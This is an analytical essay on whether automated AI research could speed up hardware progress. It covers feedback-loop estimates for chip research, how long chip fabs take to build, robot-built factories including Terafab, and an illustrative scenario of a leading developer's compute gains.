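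A model can learn on the job only if the chip-maker gives it access. The chip-maker could run the model on site to avoid sending secret data to an AI developer. TrendForce reports that SK hynix plans to install 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Cheongju for its own AI agents and factory simulations. But a leading developer that keeps its best model in-house to protect it from theft may also be unwilling to put a copy in a chip-maker's fab.

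## Whether faster hardware research would keep accelerating

AI could speed up chip design and get more chips out of existing fabs, but such gains might come only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one arrive sooner. Better chips could have this effect because AI researchers run on chips. With better chips, the same budget runs more AI researchers and trains more capable ones, which then design even better chips.

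A feedback loop can be too weak to speed up progress much. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips already power better chip-design tools, yet keeping hardware progress steady has taken more and more research labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier. Engineers who could copy documents easily could presumably design the next photocopier slightly faster, but this feedback died out almost instantly.

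### When a feedback loop accelerates

As with software, whether the loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two. For chips, output is usually measured as computing power per dollar.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the idea with a numerical example. Suppose a field has received 200 units of research and produces 20 units of output a month. It puts a tenth of that output, 2 units, back into research, so its stock of research grows by 1% a month. Once the stock reaches 400 units, 1% growth requires 4 units a month. If output has doubled to 40 by then, a tenth of it is 4 units, and growth stays at 1%. If output has quadrupled to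 80, a tenth is 8 units, and growth rises to 2%.

The table extends the example to a field with weak returns.

| r | Effect on output of doubling the research | Monthly growth at 200, 400 and 800 units | Months taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 1%, 0.7%, 0.5% | 83, 117, 166 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 1%, 1%, 1% | 69, 69, 69 |
| 2 | Four times as much | 1%, 2%, 4% | 50, 25, 12.5 |

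The world's population growth accelerated for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, as accelerating growth eventually must.

### Forethought's estimate for chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill at Forethought estimate r for chip technology in four steps. Chip technology here means all research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, but not building factories.

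| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Compare past hardware progress with all spending on hardware research | About 5 |
| Count only the thinking, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | About 3 |
| Allow for better hardware also making AI more capable | About 6 |
| Allow for returns getting worse over time | About 4 |

They then lower the figure by an unstated amount because some experts think today's chip technology is close to its limits. They still think r is comfortably above 1, and they put the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at about 65%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

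If r were 4, acceleration would be almost certain, so the 65% mostly reflects doubt about the steps. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their work a rough research note.

The starting figure of 5 for r comes from Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*, which estimates that computing power per dollar has recently grown by about 25% a year and real hardware investment by about 5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r. The report describes the numbers in the relevant chapter as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The result is very sensitive to the investment estimate. If investment had grown by 8% a year, r would be about 3.

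### Why Moore's law needed more researchers

Moore's law is the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher contributes far less to growth than before, which seems to make any feedback loop harder to sustain.

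The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, this number grew by about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year (both rates are continuously compounded). Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, the same as Forethought's starting figure.

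Both readings are correct. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors per chip doubled more than 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while the number of researchers rose only 18-fold. Keeping the pace of doubling steady required only about 15% more researchers each time.

Those researchers were people, so better chips did not produce more of them. The industry had to hire them, and it did so because demand for better chips was growing quickly. But if AIs do the research and chips become twice as good, the same spending on chips runs twice as many researchers. Only 15% more are needed to maintain the pace, so the rest can speed it up.

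The working paper uses a simple growth formula, in which A is the level of chip technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. If S is fixed, growth slows as A rises. If S rises in proportion to A, as it would with AI researchers on a fixed budget, growth is proportional to A^(1 − β) and accelerates whenever β is below 1. Here r equals 1/β, so growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

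Chips have the smallest β of the fields for which the working paper reports a decline in research productivity and a value of β.

| Field | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

The comparison depends on how we measure output. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't worth twice as much to most buyers, whereas twice as much corn feeds twice as many people. But computing power is a reasonable measure for the AI loop, because the number of AI researchers that chips can run rises roughly in proportion to it.

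The formula also implies that a one-time increase in research would have a long-lasting effect on chips even without a feedback loop. Suppose the number of researchers and the resources they need suddenly grew tenfold, then stayed fixed. Chips would improve ten times as fast at first. Each doubling would then reduce the pace by 13%, so the pace would halve after five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement.

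### How firm is the figure of 5?

The estimate of r depends on what counts as chip research. Research effort rose only 8-fold by the working paper's narrowest industry-wide measure, which gives an r of about 7, and 26-fold by its broadest, which gives 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives 2.6, but Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth greatly overstates the field's.

Dividing one growth rate by another also assumes that research had been growing steadily for a long time before 1971, but the industry was young then. If all earlier research amounted to only five years of work at the 1971 rate, cumulative research grew about 52-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold, and r was about 3.8. Keeping the 18-fold figure but using Davidson's 25% growth in computing power per dollar instead of the 35% growth in transistors gives an r of about 3.7.

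All of these figures are well above 1, so r probably was too while people did the research. But the working paper's data end in 2014, and the AI boom has since changed the industry. Epoch AI puts the improvement in AI chips' cost-effectiveness at 30% a year, which is close to the old pace. If research spending now grows by 15% a year, r has fallen to about 1.9. We would need up-to-date figures for research spending to know whether it has.

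### More thinking without more laboratories

The historical r of 5 reflects growth in the whole research budget, which paid for cleanrooms, test wafers and machines as well as salaries. It would apply in full if AI multiplied the thinking and laboratory equipment kept pace. Forethought lowers it to 3 because AI directly supplies only the thinking.

Multiplying 5 by 0.6 is the right correction if thinking can replace equipment fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Doubling the thinking with the same equipment then counts as about 1.5 times as much research (2 to the power 0.6), however much thinking there already is.

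The acceleration could stop if thinking and equipment are harder to substitute for each other. Suppose σ is 0.5, thinking again starts at 60% of the inputs, and equipment is fixed. Ten times as much thinking then counts as only 2.2 times as much research, and even unlimited thinking would count as only 2.5 times as much. After the tenfold increase, r for further thinking is about 0.65. Forethought's next step would double this to 1.3, and its last step would cut it to 0.87, so the loop would no longer accelerate.

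*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a general model of this problem, in which AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Nobody has measured σ for chip research. Design may have a fairly high σ because engineers do most of it on computers. Process development probably has a lower σ because engineers have to wait for wafers to go through the fab to test a promising recipe.

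Hardware researchers would eventually get more and better equipment. Simulations run on chips, so better chips speed them up, and income from those chips can pay for more test wafers and machines. But the amount of research work done by AI could multiply within months, while ASML is already struggling to meet demand for its machines. In the first few years after full automation, equipment would almost certainly grow more slowly than AI research work.

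Crowding, in which researchers duplicate each other's work, could also weaken the loop. Human research effort grew by about 7% a year, and according to the working paper, duplication may be a bigger problem when research expands suddenly. If crowding were as severe as in Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison (an exponent of 0.3) and β were still 0.2, r would be 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, before allowing for scarce equipment.

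### Does better hardware count twice?

The increase in r from 3 to 6 assumes that extra computing power provides both more AI researchers and better-trained ones. Davidson had estimated that doubling training compute multiplies what a model achieves per unit of computing power by two to four. Forethought uses the lower figure, so doubling a developer's computing power gives it twice as many researchers, each twice as productive. Research capacity then quadruples, which is two doublings instead of one, so r doubles.

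This is the same as setting γ to 1 in Davidson's online calculator. If γ were 0.5, r would rise from 3 to only 4.5. If more capable models were no better at chip research, r would stay at 3.

A larger training run probably produces a better AI chip designer, but the gain may be smaller than in software. An AI engineer that reasons twice as well may need fewer test wafers, but each one takes just as long to process. The developer also has to obtain the new chips and train a model on them before it benefits.

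Forethought's conclusion holds without the doubling. If r stays at 3 and the last step still reduces it by a third, the final figure is 2. Whether equipment can keep up therefore matters more, because severe shortages could bring r below 1 with or without the doubling.

Forethought gives no calculation for the last step, the cut from 6 to 4. The original figure of 5 already allows for ideas becoming harder to find at the historical rate, so this cut accounts for returns diminishing faster than they have in the past. How much faster they diminish depends partly on how far today's chips are from their physical limits.

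### Physical limits

In their companion paper, Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach, and about a millionfold if it came close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat each time it erases a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further.

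If chips keep improving by 30% a year, a hundredfold improvement would take about 18 years and a millionfold improvement about 53. If research accelerated, much of this improvement could come sooner. If r stayed at 3, a hundredfold improvement would require less than a fivefold increase in cumulative research, and a millionfold improvement would require a hundredfold increase.

Davidson and colleagues equate a millionfold improvement in chips with only about two jumps in AI ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, since each such jump has taken roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The hundredfold improvement available within the current approach would be about two-thirds of one jump.

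The hundredfold limit matters more for the first years after automation. All the evidence that r was once about 5 comes from decades of shrinking silicon transistors. Going much further would require a different kind of device, and returns to research on that could be much lower, or much higher at first.

These limits also concern energy, while the estimate of r concerns cost. Chips could keep getting cheaper to make after their energy efficiency stops improving. They could also stay expensive and never come near Landauer's limit. In either case, r would eventually fall below 1 and growth would slow.

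### Hardware in a network of research fields

Chip research would not have to sustain acceleration by itself, because better software also increases the number of AI researchers available to work on chips, and better chips speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in others.

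Automation creates two feedback loops in the model. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, progress raises output, and some of the extra income pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if each sector's own loop is too weak to do so alone.

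A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reached a singularity within six years, meaning that growth went to infinity at a definite date. The simulation assumed full automation of software research but automation of only 5% of research in the other sectors. Tasks that AI could not yet do slowed growth, but they did not prevent the singularity if automation spread to them fast enough.

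A simplified calculation shows how such a small share could matter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up the r of each loop and check whether the total exceeds 1, a rule taken from an earlier presentation of this research. If AI does only part of a field's research, and the rest does not become a strict bottleneck, we can multiply that field's r by AI's share.

Suppose software research is fully automated and has an r of 0.8, so software progress would fade without help from hardware. If hardware research has an r of 5 and AI does 5% of it, hardware adds 0.25. The total is 1.05, just above the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. If software had an r of only 0.5, AI would have to do more than 10% of hardware research. OpenAI's models already do some hardware research, such as shrinking circuits, though nobody has measured their share of the field.

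Hardware matters in this calculation because its past returns were so high. If scarce equipment reduced its r to 1, AI's 5% share would add just 0.05. Forethought's own estimate rises only modestly, from about 65% for the chip technology loop alone to about 75% when combined with the software loop.

### Time to go round the loop

Acceleration can also be very slow if the total is only slightly above 1, and the sum leaves out how long each round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that economists' models have neglected this delay, which he calls the generation time. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a definite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed delay, progress can still keep accelerating, but it stays finite at every date.

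The delay is especially long for chips. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year at Nvidia's recent rate of growth. That estimate is optimistic for a design that still needs testing. In the earlier 36-month chip design example, 18 months pass between tape-out and volume production.

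New research also takes time to add much to the large stock of past research. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers a world in which real hardware investment grows by 17% a year instead of 5%. In that world, computing power per dollar improves up to 2.4-fold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold before, but only after many years. Automated researchers could expand the research effort much faster than this, though they would still have to wait for factories.

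Suppose each round takes two years, and the first doubles the performance of chips, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight. Chips would then be 64 times as good after six years, compared with about five times on the present trend. After the first two years, though, they would be only twice as good, compared with 1.7 times on the present trend.

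## Whether AI and robots could build chip factories faster

Better designs and higher yields get more computing power out of existing fabs. To go further, chip-makers need new fabs, which currently raise chip output by about 20% a year. Without robots, AI can do only part of the work of building a fab, because much of it takes place on a building site.

### From empty site to full output

A chip-maker first finds a site, designs the fab and applies for permits. In the three construction phases defined by SEMI, an industry association, contractors put up the building, fit it out with power, pipes and ventilation, and then install and connect the chip-making machines. Engineers run test wafers until the whole process gives reliable results, a stage called qualification. The chip-maker then starts selling chips, but takes another year or two to add machines, improve the yield and reach full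 output.

| Stage | Rough time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 3–12 months, sometimes years | Planning and official reviews |
| Shell and cleanroom | 12–24 months | Construction work |
| Delivery and installation of machines | 6–12 months, partly alongside the fit-out | Toolmakers and specialist installers |
| Qualification | 3–9 months, partly alongside installation | Test wafers |
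| Ramp to full output | 12–24 months | More machines and better yields |

The range for the ramp comes from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, and the other ranges are rough judgements. According to SemiWiki, Wei said in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. A fab for a brand-new process takes longer because engineers must also develop the process. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the total at five to seven years and said there were no shortcuts.

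Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. Building a large fab takes 30–40 million hours of work. The finished fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, or 100,000 connections in total. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) quotes ASML as saying that a single EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers.

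### Fast and slow places to build

According to Exyte, fabs take about twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan, measured from permits and design until the fab is ready for wafers. VerWey instead measured from the start of construction to the start of production, and averaged that time across 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020.

| Place | Exyte's recent estimate | VerWey's average, 1990–2020 |
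|---|---|---|
| Japan | Not given | 19 months |
| Taiwan | 19 months | 21 months |
| Europe | 34 months | 23 months (with the Middle East) |
| United States | 38 months | 24 months (all the Americas) |

The gap is much smaller in VerWey's figures, partly because they leave out permits and design, and partly because American construction used to be faster. The average US construction time rose from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s.

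Individual fabs vary just as much. Exyte's example from Taiwan, a very large fab, took about 20 months. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024, although it makes older kinds of chips. In Dresden, Germany, TSMC and its partners broke ground in August 2024 and planned to start production in late 2027, about 40 months later.

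The best-known American case is TSMC's first fab in Arizona. TIME's *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona* (2020) reported a plan to start construction in 2021 and finish by 2024. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to SemiWiki. Construction took less than four years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives a figure of nearly five years from groundbreaking, but that is closer to the time since the announcement.

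Fortune (2024) blames TSMC's early trouble in Arizona on labour disputes and a shortage of people who could install advanced machines. TSMC has since found reliable contractors there and hopes to build its later American fabs in about two years, as it does in Taiwan.

Experience seems to explain much of the difference between countries. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews build fabs every day and don't need the detail. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* explains that American builders also lose time because they don't work around the clock and permits take longer. The most detailed kind of federal environmental review took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS*. Not every fab needs one, and in 2024 Congress exempted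 many of the fabs it subsidises.

### What AI could shorten without robots

Design, scheduling and permit applications are done on computers, so AI could do them much faster. It could also make up for some missing experience, for example by telling a crew in Texas what a crew in Taiwan knows. If that brought American construction up to Taiwan's pace, each American fab would open about a year and a half sooner. The gain would be much smaller in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants.

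Exyte already offers virtual commissioning, in which engineers simulate the whole fab before it is built to find problems while changes are still cheap. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* reports that using the method on a very large German fab lowered energy use and running costs, but it reports no time saved. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, Exyte's Ricky To says that construction companies usually learn only when a project ends, whereas software companies learn throughout. He wants builders to find mistakes earlier, which AI should be good at.

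None of this evidence includes a measured case of AI getting a fab open sooner, and the evidence for robots is no better. Exyte expects robots to ease the shortage of construction workers but gives no example from a fab. On other building sites, contractors use robots for narrow jobs such as marking floor plans and drilling ceilings.

AI might help most after the building is finished. Qualification and the ramp to full output depend on process engineers finding out why some chips fail, and fabs already use AI for parts of that work. Shortening the ramp from two years to one would gain a fab as much output as opening several months earlier.

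Chip-makers buy their machines from other companies. TSMC says it foresees no bottleneck in its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. A chip-maker that suddenly wanted its next fab a year early could not count on getting the machines in time, since the toolmaker ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It might finish the cleanroom and have no machines to install.

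### When robots could matter

Most of the 30–40 million hours go into physical work, so construction can't speed up greatly without more workers or robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt the trend is reliable because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

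Even so, a shortage of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a robot could do everything a construction worker does, at the same speed, for 7,000 hours a year, a two-year fab project would need 2,100–2,900 robots. The 20 or so fabs that TSMC is trying to build at once would need around 50,000. If output keeps doubling every six months, manufacturers will make about 64,000 humanoid robots in 2026.

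These robots lack skill. Workers fitting out a fab have to join pipes in cramped spaces without contaminating them, and connect machines worth many millions of dollars. Tesla's Optimus, one of the most heavily funded humanoids, still has trouble with its hands. Elon Musk expects to solve this by the end of 2027 and to begin delivering robots to customers then, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips*. Tesla has started early production, but thinks it needs at least another year to reach its goal of about 20,000 robots a week.

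If humanoid robots became really useful, demand would surge and parts would run short. Each robot has 20–40 reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's supply of the scarcest types is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible.

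Fab builders wouldn't have to wait for millions of robots, because they need only thousands and could outbid most other buyers. But building a fab and bringing it to full output would still take years. If a chip-maker got capable robots at the start of 2028 and they cut construction from 30 months to 15, production would start in spring 2029. With an 18-month ramp, the fab would reach full output in autumn 2030. This assumes that Musk's date for robot hands is right and that robots then learn the trade immediately, so full output in the early 2030s is a more realistic guess.

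### Terafab

The most ambitious attempt to build a fab quickly is Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla in Grimes County, Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) describes a planned building of 100 million square feet, more than five times the size of the world's largest building today. It is meant to make and package both processors and memory. The goal is a terawatt of chips a year, more than thirty times what the world is adding in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Bernstein estimates that that output would take 142–358 ordinary fabs.

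TSMC is considering a fab one county away, on a very different schedule. The TSMC figures come from the company's application for a local tax break, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

| | Terafab, first phase | TSMC's proposed Texas fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | $16.8 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Start of construction | Late 2026 | 2027 |
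| Target for production | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | 2031 |
| Time from start to production | About two years | About four years |

TSMC's longer schedule is more believable than SpaceX and Tesla's, because TSMC has built dozens of fabs while they have built none, and it has little reason to exaggerate the wait. TSMC also expects to need more than 18,000 construction workers at the peak in 2029.

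Musk put "big error bars" on the 2028 date, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. By early December 2026 the project had barely begun. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites industry data that put the start of the first phase in October. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports that the construction period opened on 1 December, while county officials were still reviewing permits.

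A smaller research fab near Austin, where Tesla broke ground in April 2026, is further along. SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, which would allow the first wafers in early 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. Musk wants a working test chip by May or June 2027. The schedule has already slipped once. Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* reported in August that the research fab would make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in late 2026 or early 2027.

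The first phase is also small compared with the terawatt goal. At Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of $6 billion of fab spending per gigawatt of yearly output, the first phase's $16.8 billion would provide less than 3 gigawatts a year. Musk expects to spend more than $100 billion in the long run, but $100 billion would provide only about 17 gigawatts a year.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that Musk has thanked ASML and other suppliers for delivering machines early. This may help Terafab without increasing the world's supply of chips. When ASML has sold all the EUV machines it can make, sending one to Texas sooner makes another chip-maker wait longer.

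### What faster construction would add

If every fab opened earlier, chip-makers would get a one-time gain in output. The middle of Wei's ranges is 30 months to build a fab and 18 more to ramp up production. Halving the building time would bring each fab to full output 15 months sooner. Because fabs add 20% to chip output each year, output at any date would be about 26% higher than otherwise. That equals two and a half months of compute growth if compute triples each year. This estimate also assumes that toolmakers could deliver their machines 15 months early.

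For a lasting gain, chip-makers would have to build more fabs each year as well as finishing them sooner. Suppose new fabs raised output by 1.4 times a year instead of 1.2. The growth in compute would then be:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.4 (new fabs) × 1.8 (wafers diverted from other devices) ≈ 3.5

Compute would grow 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, an increase of about a sixth. Each year at the higher rate would put compute another 1.7 months ahead of the old trend. The stock of chips would gain only about 1.1 months in the first year, because a third of the chips at the end of that year would be old.

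By the time robots can build fabs, AI companies will probably have taken most of the wafers that phones and laptops use now. Without that source of growth, the same change raises growth from about 1.7-fold a year to almost 2-fold. Each year would then add 3.6 months to the lead. The effect compounds, so after five years of faster growth, chip-makers would be making 2.2 times as many chips as they otherwise would.

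Raising the factor to 1.4 would require many more EUV machines. Chip-makers will start 2027 with roughly 300–350, so 40% growth in a year would take 120–140 new ones. ASML plans to be able to make about 85 in 2027. New factory buildings would not make up the difference, though faster EUV models and upgrades to existing machines could make up some of it.

Other industries have expanded this fast in emergencies. Denain and Rivière studied sudden surges in demand, including those for American tanks in the Second World War and drones in the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4–2.2 times as large. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 means multiplying it by only 1.17. But the United States still needed four years in wartime to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, and an EUV machine is far harder to make.

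### Robots that build fabs that run robots

The chip-production loop would begin once robots could build and run fabs without people. The fabs would make chips, the chips would run more AI, and the AI would design better robots and direct more of them. In Davidson and colleagues' definition, robots would also mine and transport the raw materials. They expect this loop to start last, after the feedback loops in software and chip technology, because it needs advanced robots and involves so many different tasks.

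Davidson and colleagues argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many things, including robots and fabs, so doubling the inputs at least doubles the output. That makes r at least 1. If the robots also get even slightly better at their work as they multiply, r rises above 1 and growth accelerates. They think this loop is about 80% likely to accelerate by itself, and about 90% likely to in combination with the other two. As with their other estimates, human obstacles would lower the true chance.

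The argument holds only if every input to chip production doubles. Suppose robots and AI make up 80% of the inputs by cost, and the other 20% stays fixed. If robots can partly make up for the missing inputs (an elasticity of substitution of 1), doubling the robots produces only 1.7 times as many chips, so r is 0.8. If they can't, because every advanced wafer needs an EUV machine, extra robots add nothing once those machines are running at full capacity.

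Robots could in principle build EUV machines too, and the mirrors inside them. But specialists at Zeiss and similar companies hold much of the knowledge, and AI would have to learn or rediscover it. The long chain of toolmakers is probably the most serious objection to faster factory building for the first ten years, but the objection weakens as robots take over more of the chain.

Raw materials seem less of a problem. If chip production grew a thousandfold, miners would have to use poorer ores and put more work into each tonne. Davidson and colleagues reply that when materials became scarce in the past, innovation more than made up for it. But growth was much slower then, and people had decades to find substitutes. Still, a chip contains very little material for its price, so chipmakers could pay a lot more for materials before chips became much more expensive.

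Energy is a tighter limit. A terawatt of chips running continuously would use more than a quarter as much electricity as the world does now, and Terafab is meant to make that many every year. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could raise effective compute about 100,000-fold before reaching physical limits on Earth, so energy doesn't rule out a long period of acceleration. But robots would have to build the power plants as well as the chip factories.

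Local opposition could still delay a chip factory, because robots can't speed up public hearings. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* reports that nearly 900 residents of Grimes County signed a petition against Terafab, and that a filing about its use of reservoir water and gas generators caused anger at a hearing. The county still exempted the project from property tax in return for fixed payments, so opposition doesn't always cause much delay. Builders can also go elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues suggest that China and the Gulf states might play a large part in this loop because they have strong industries and more permissive rules.

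The 80% estimate is about whether growth would eventually accelerate, so the first rounds could still be slow. Factories for humanoid robots can be built in six to nine months in China, according to Denain and Rivière, but a fab today needs about four years to reach full output. If each round of the loop took four years and doubled chip output, new fabs would raise output 1.19-fold a year, no faster than they do now. For growth of 1.4-fold a year, output would have to double every two years.

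## How much the channels add together, and when

Renting chips that are already running is the fastest way to get more compute, and building fabs is the slowest. Because of these delays, most of the channels would contribute little in the first year after AI R&D is fully automated, but several could be contributing at once by the third year.

### From weeks to years

The table shows how long a leading developer might wait for its first extra compute if work began on the day of full automation. The last column shows how long the software progress made during each wait would take at the usual pace, assuming software advances five times as fast after automation.

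| Source of compute | Wait for the first extra compute | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips that are already running | 1–3 months | 5–15 months |
| Raising the yield of existing fabs | 6–12 months | 2.5–5 years |
| Outbidding others for new capacity | 1–2 years | 5–10 years |
| A new chip design | About 22 months | 9 years |
| A new fab | 2–3 years | 10–15 years |

The estimate for yields is a rough judgement. A wafer takes 14–20 weeks to process, and a finished chip may take another three months to start running in a data centre. Even a recipe that worked on the first try would add no compute for about half a year. The 22-month estimate for a new design comes from the earlier 36-month example, with the design stage five times as fast.

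The first chips of a new design are also only a small part of the world's stock of compute, and a better design spreads more slowly when that stock grows more slowly. The stock doubles in under eight months if it triples each year, but takes about 16 months to double if it grows 1.7-fold a year.

Work on chips might not begin immediately either, because AI that can do all AI research may still lack some skills that chip research needs. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that once AI R&D is fully automated, he expects AI to beat humans at every job, probably within a year. If chip design started a year late, the first new design would arrive after 34 months.

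### How one channel feeds another

The leader uses its revenue to rent chips, and its bids raise the price of compute for everyone. Higher prices make it worthwhile for chip-makers to pay for more research, upgrade their machines and start new fabs. An owner that rents out its chips can also spend the rent on new ones, as SpaceX did in 2026.

Other interactions reduce the total. A leader that pays more for each rented chip has less money left to order new ones. A leader that keeps its best model secret earns less revenue and can give chip-makers less help. We also have to avoid double-counting. If the leader uses extra revenue to outbid a rival for 10,000 chips, we should count those chips once, even though both the revenue and takeover channels contributed.

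Gains from different channels multiply. If a leader doubles its share of the world's compute and better manufacturing makes the world's total 1.3 times as large, the leader has 2.6 times as much compute as it otherwise would. The gains add when they are converted to years of trend growth, because the conversion uses logarithms. If the trend is 1.7-fold growth a year, the doubling equals 1.3 years of growth and the manufacturing gain equals 0.5 years, for a total of 1.8 years.

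### An illustrative three-year scenario

Suppose a leader has 15% of the world's compute when it fully automates its research. Without automation, the world's compute would grow 1.7-fold a year and the leader's share would stay the same. That growth rate fits the early 2030s, after AI companies have taken most of the wafers that now go into phones and laptops.

The leader quickly rents chips equal to 5% of the world's starting stock and keeps them for three years. This raises its compute by a third, a somewhat larger increase than Anthropic got from Colossus 1. The other inputs change from year to year.

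| Input | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of new chips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Extra chips because prices are higher | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Extra chips from better yields | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra computing power per chip from new designs | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Extra chips from new fabs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These inputs are illustrative, and other reasonable choices would give different results. The 12% assumes that world spending doubles and the supply elasticity is 0.2. The yield gains are smaller than the 28% in the earlier example of a fab that halves its losses. New designs make chips 1.5 times as good as they would otherwise have been, but they reach only the chips that would have supplied half of the computing power added in the third year.

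Forethought reports larger possible gains from design. People interviewed for a report on chip design thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as humans might improve computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. A perfect graphics chip might be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, or more. The scenario uses a modest gain because the design still has to go through a fab.

If the world starts with 100 units of compute, the leader has 15. In the first year the world adds 70 units, and the leader gets 20% of them:

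15 + 5 (rented) + 14 (bought) = 34 units

The leader has a third more than the 25.5 units it would have had on trend, a gain equal to 0.5 years of growth at the trend rate. The next table adds the channels one at a time and shows the leader's total gain after each one.

| Channels included | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
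| + outbidding others for new chips | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| + extra production because of higher prices | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| + better yields | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| + new chip designs | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| + new fabs | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

After three years, the leader has 2.9 times as much compute as it would have had without these channels, a gain equal to two years of growth at the trend rate. Outbidding others contributes the most to this gain. Rented chips provide most of the early gain, but their number is fixed, so they matter less as the total grows.

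The world as a whole gains much less. Its stock of compute ends up at 1.34 times the trend level, equal to just over half a year of growth. After the first year, other companies together have 6% less compute than they would have had otherwise. By the end of the third year they have 6% more, because better manufacturing has more than replaced the chips they lost to the leader.

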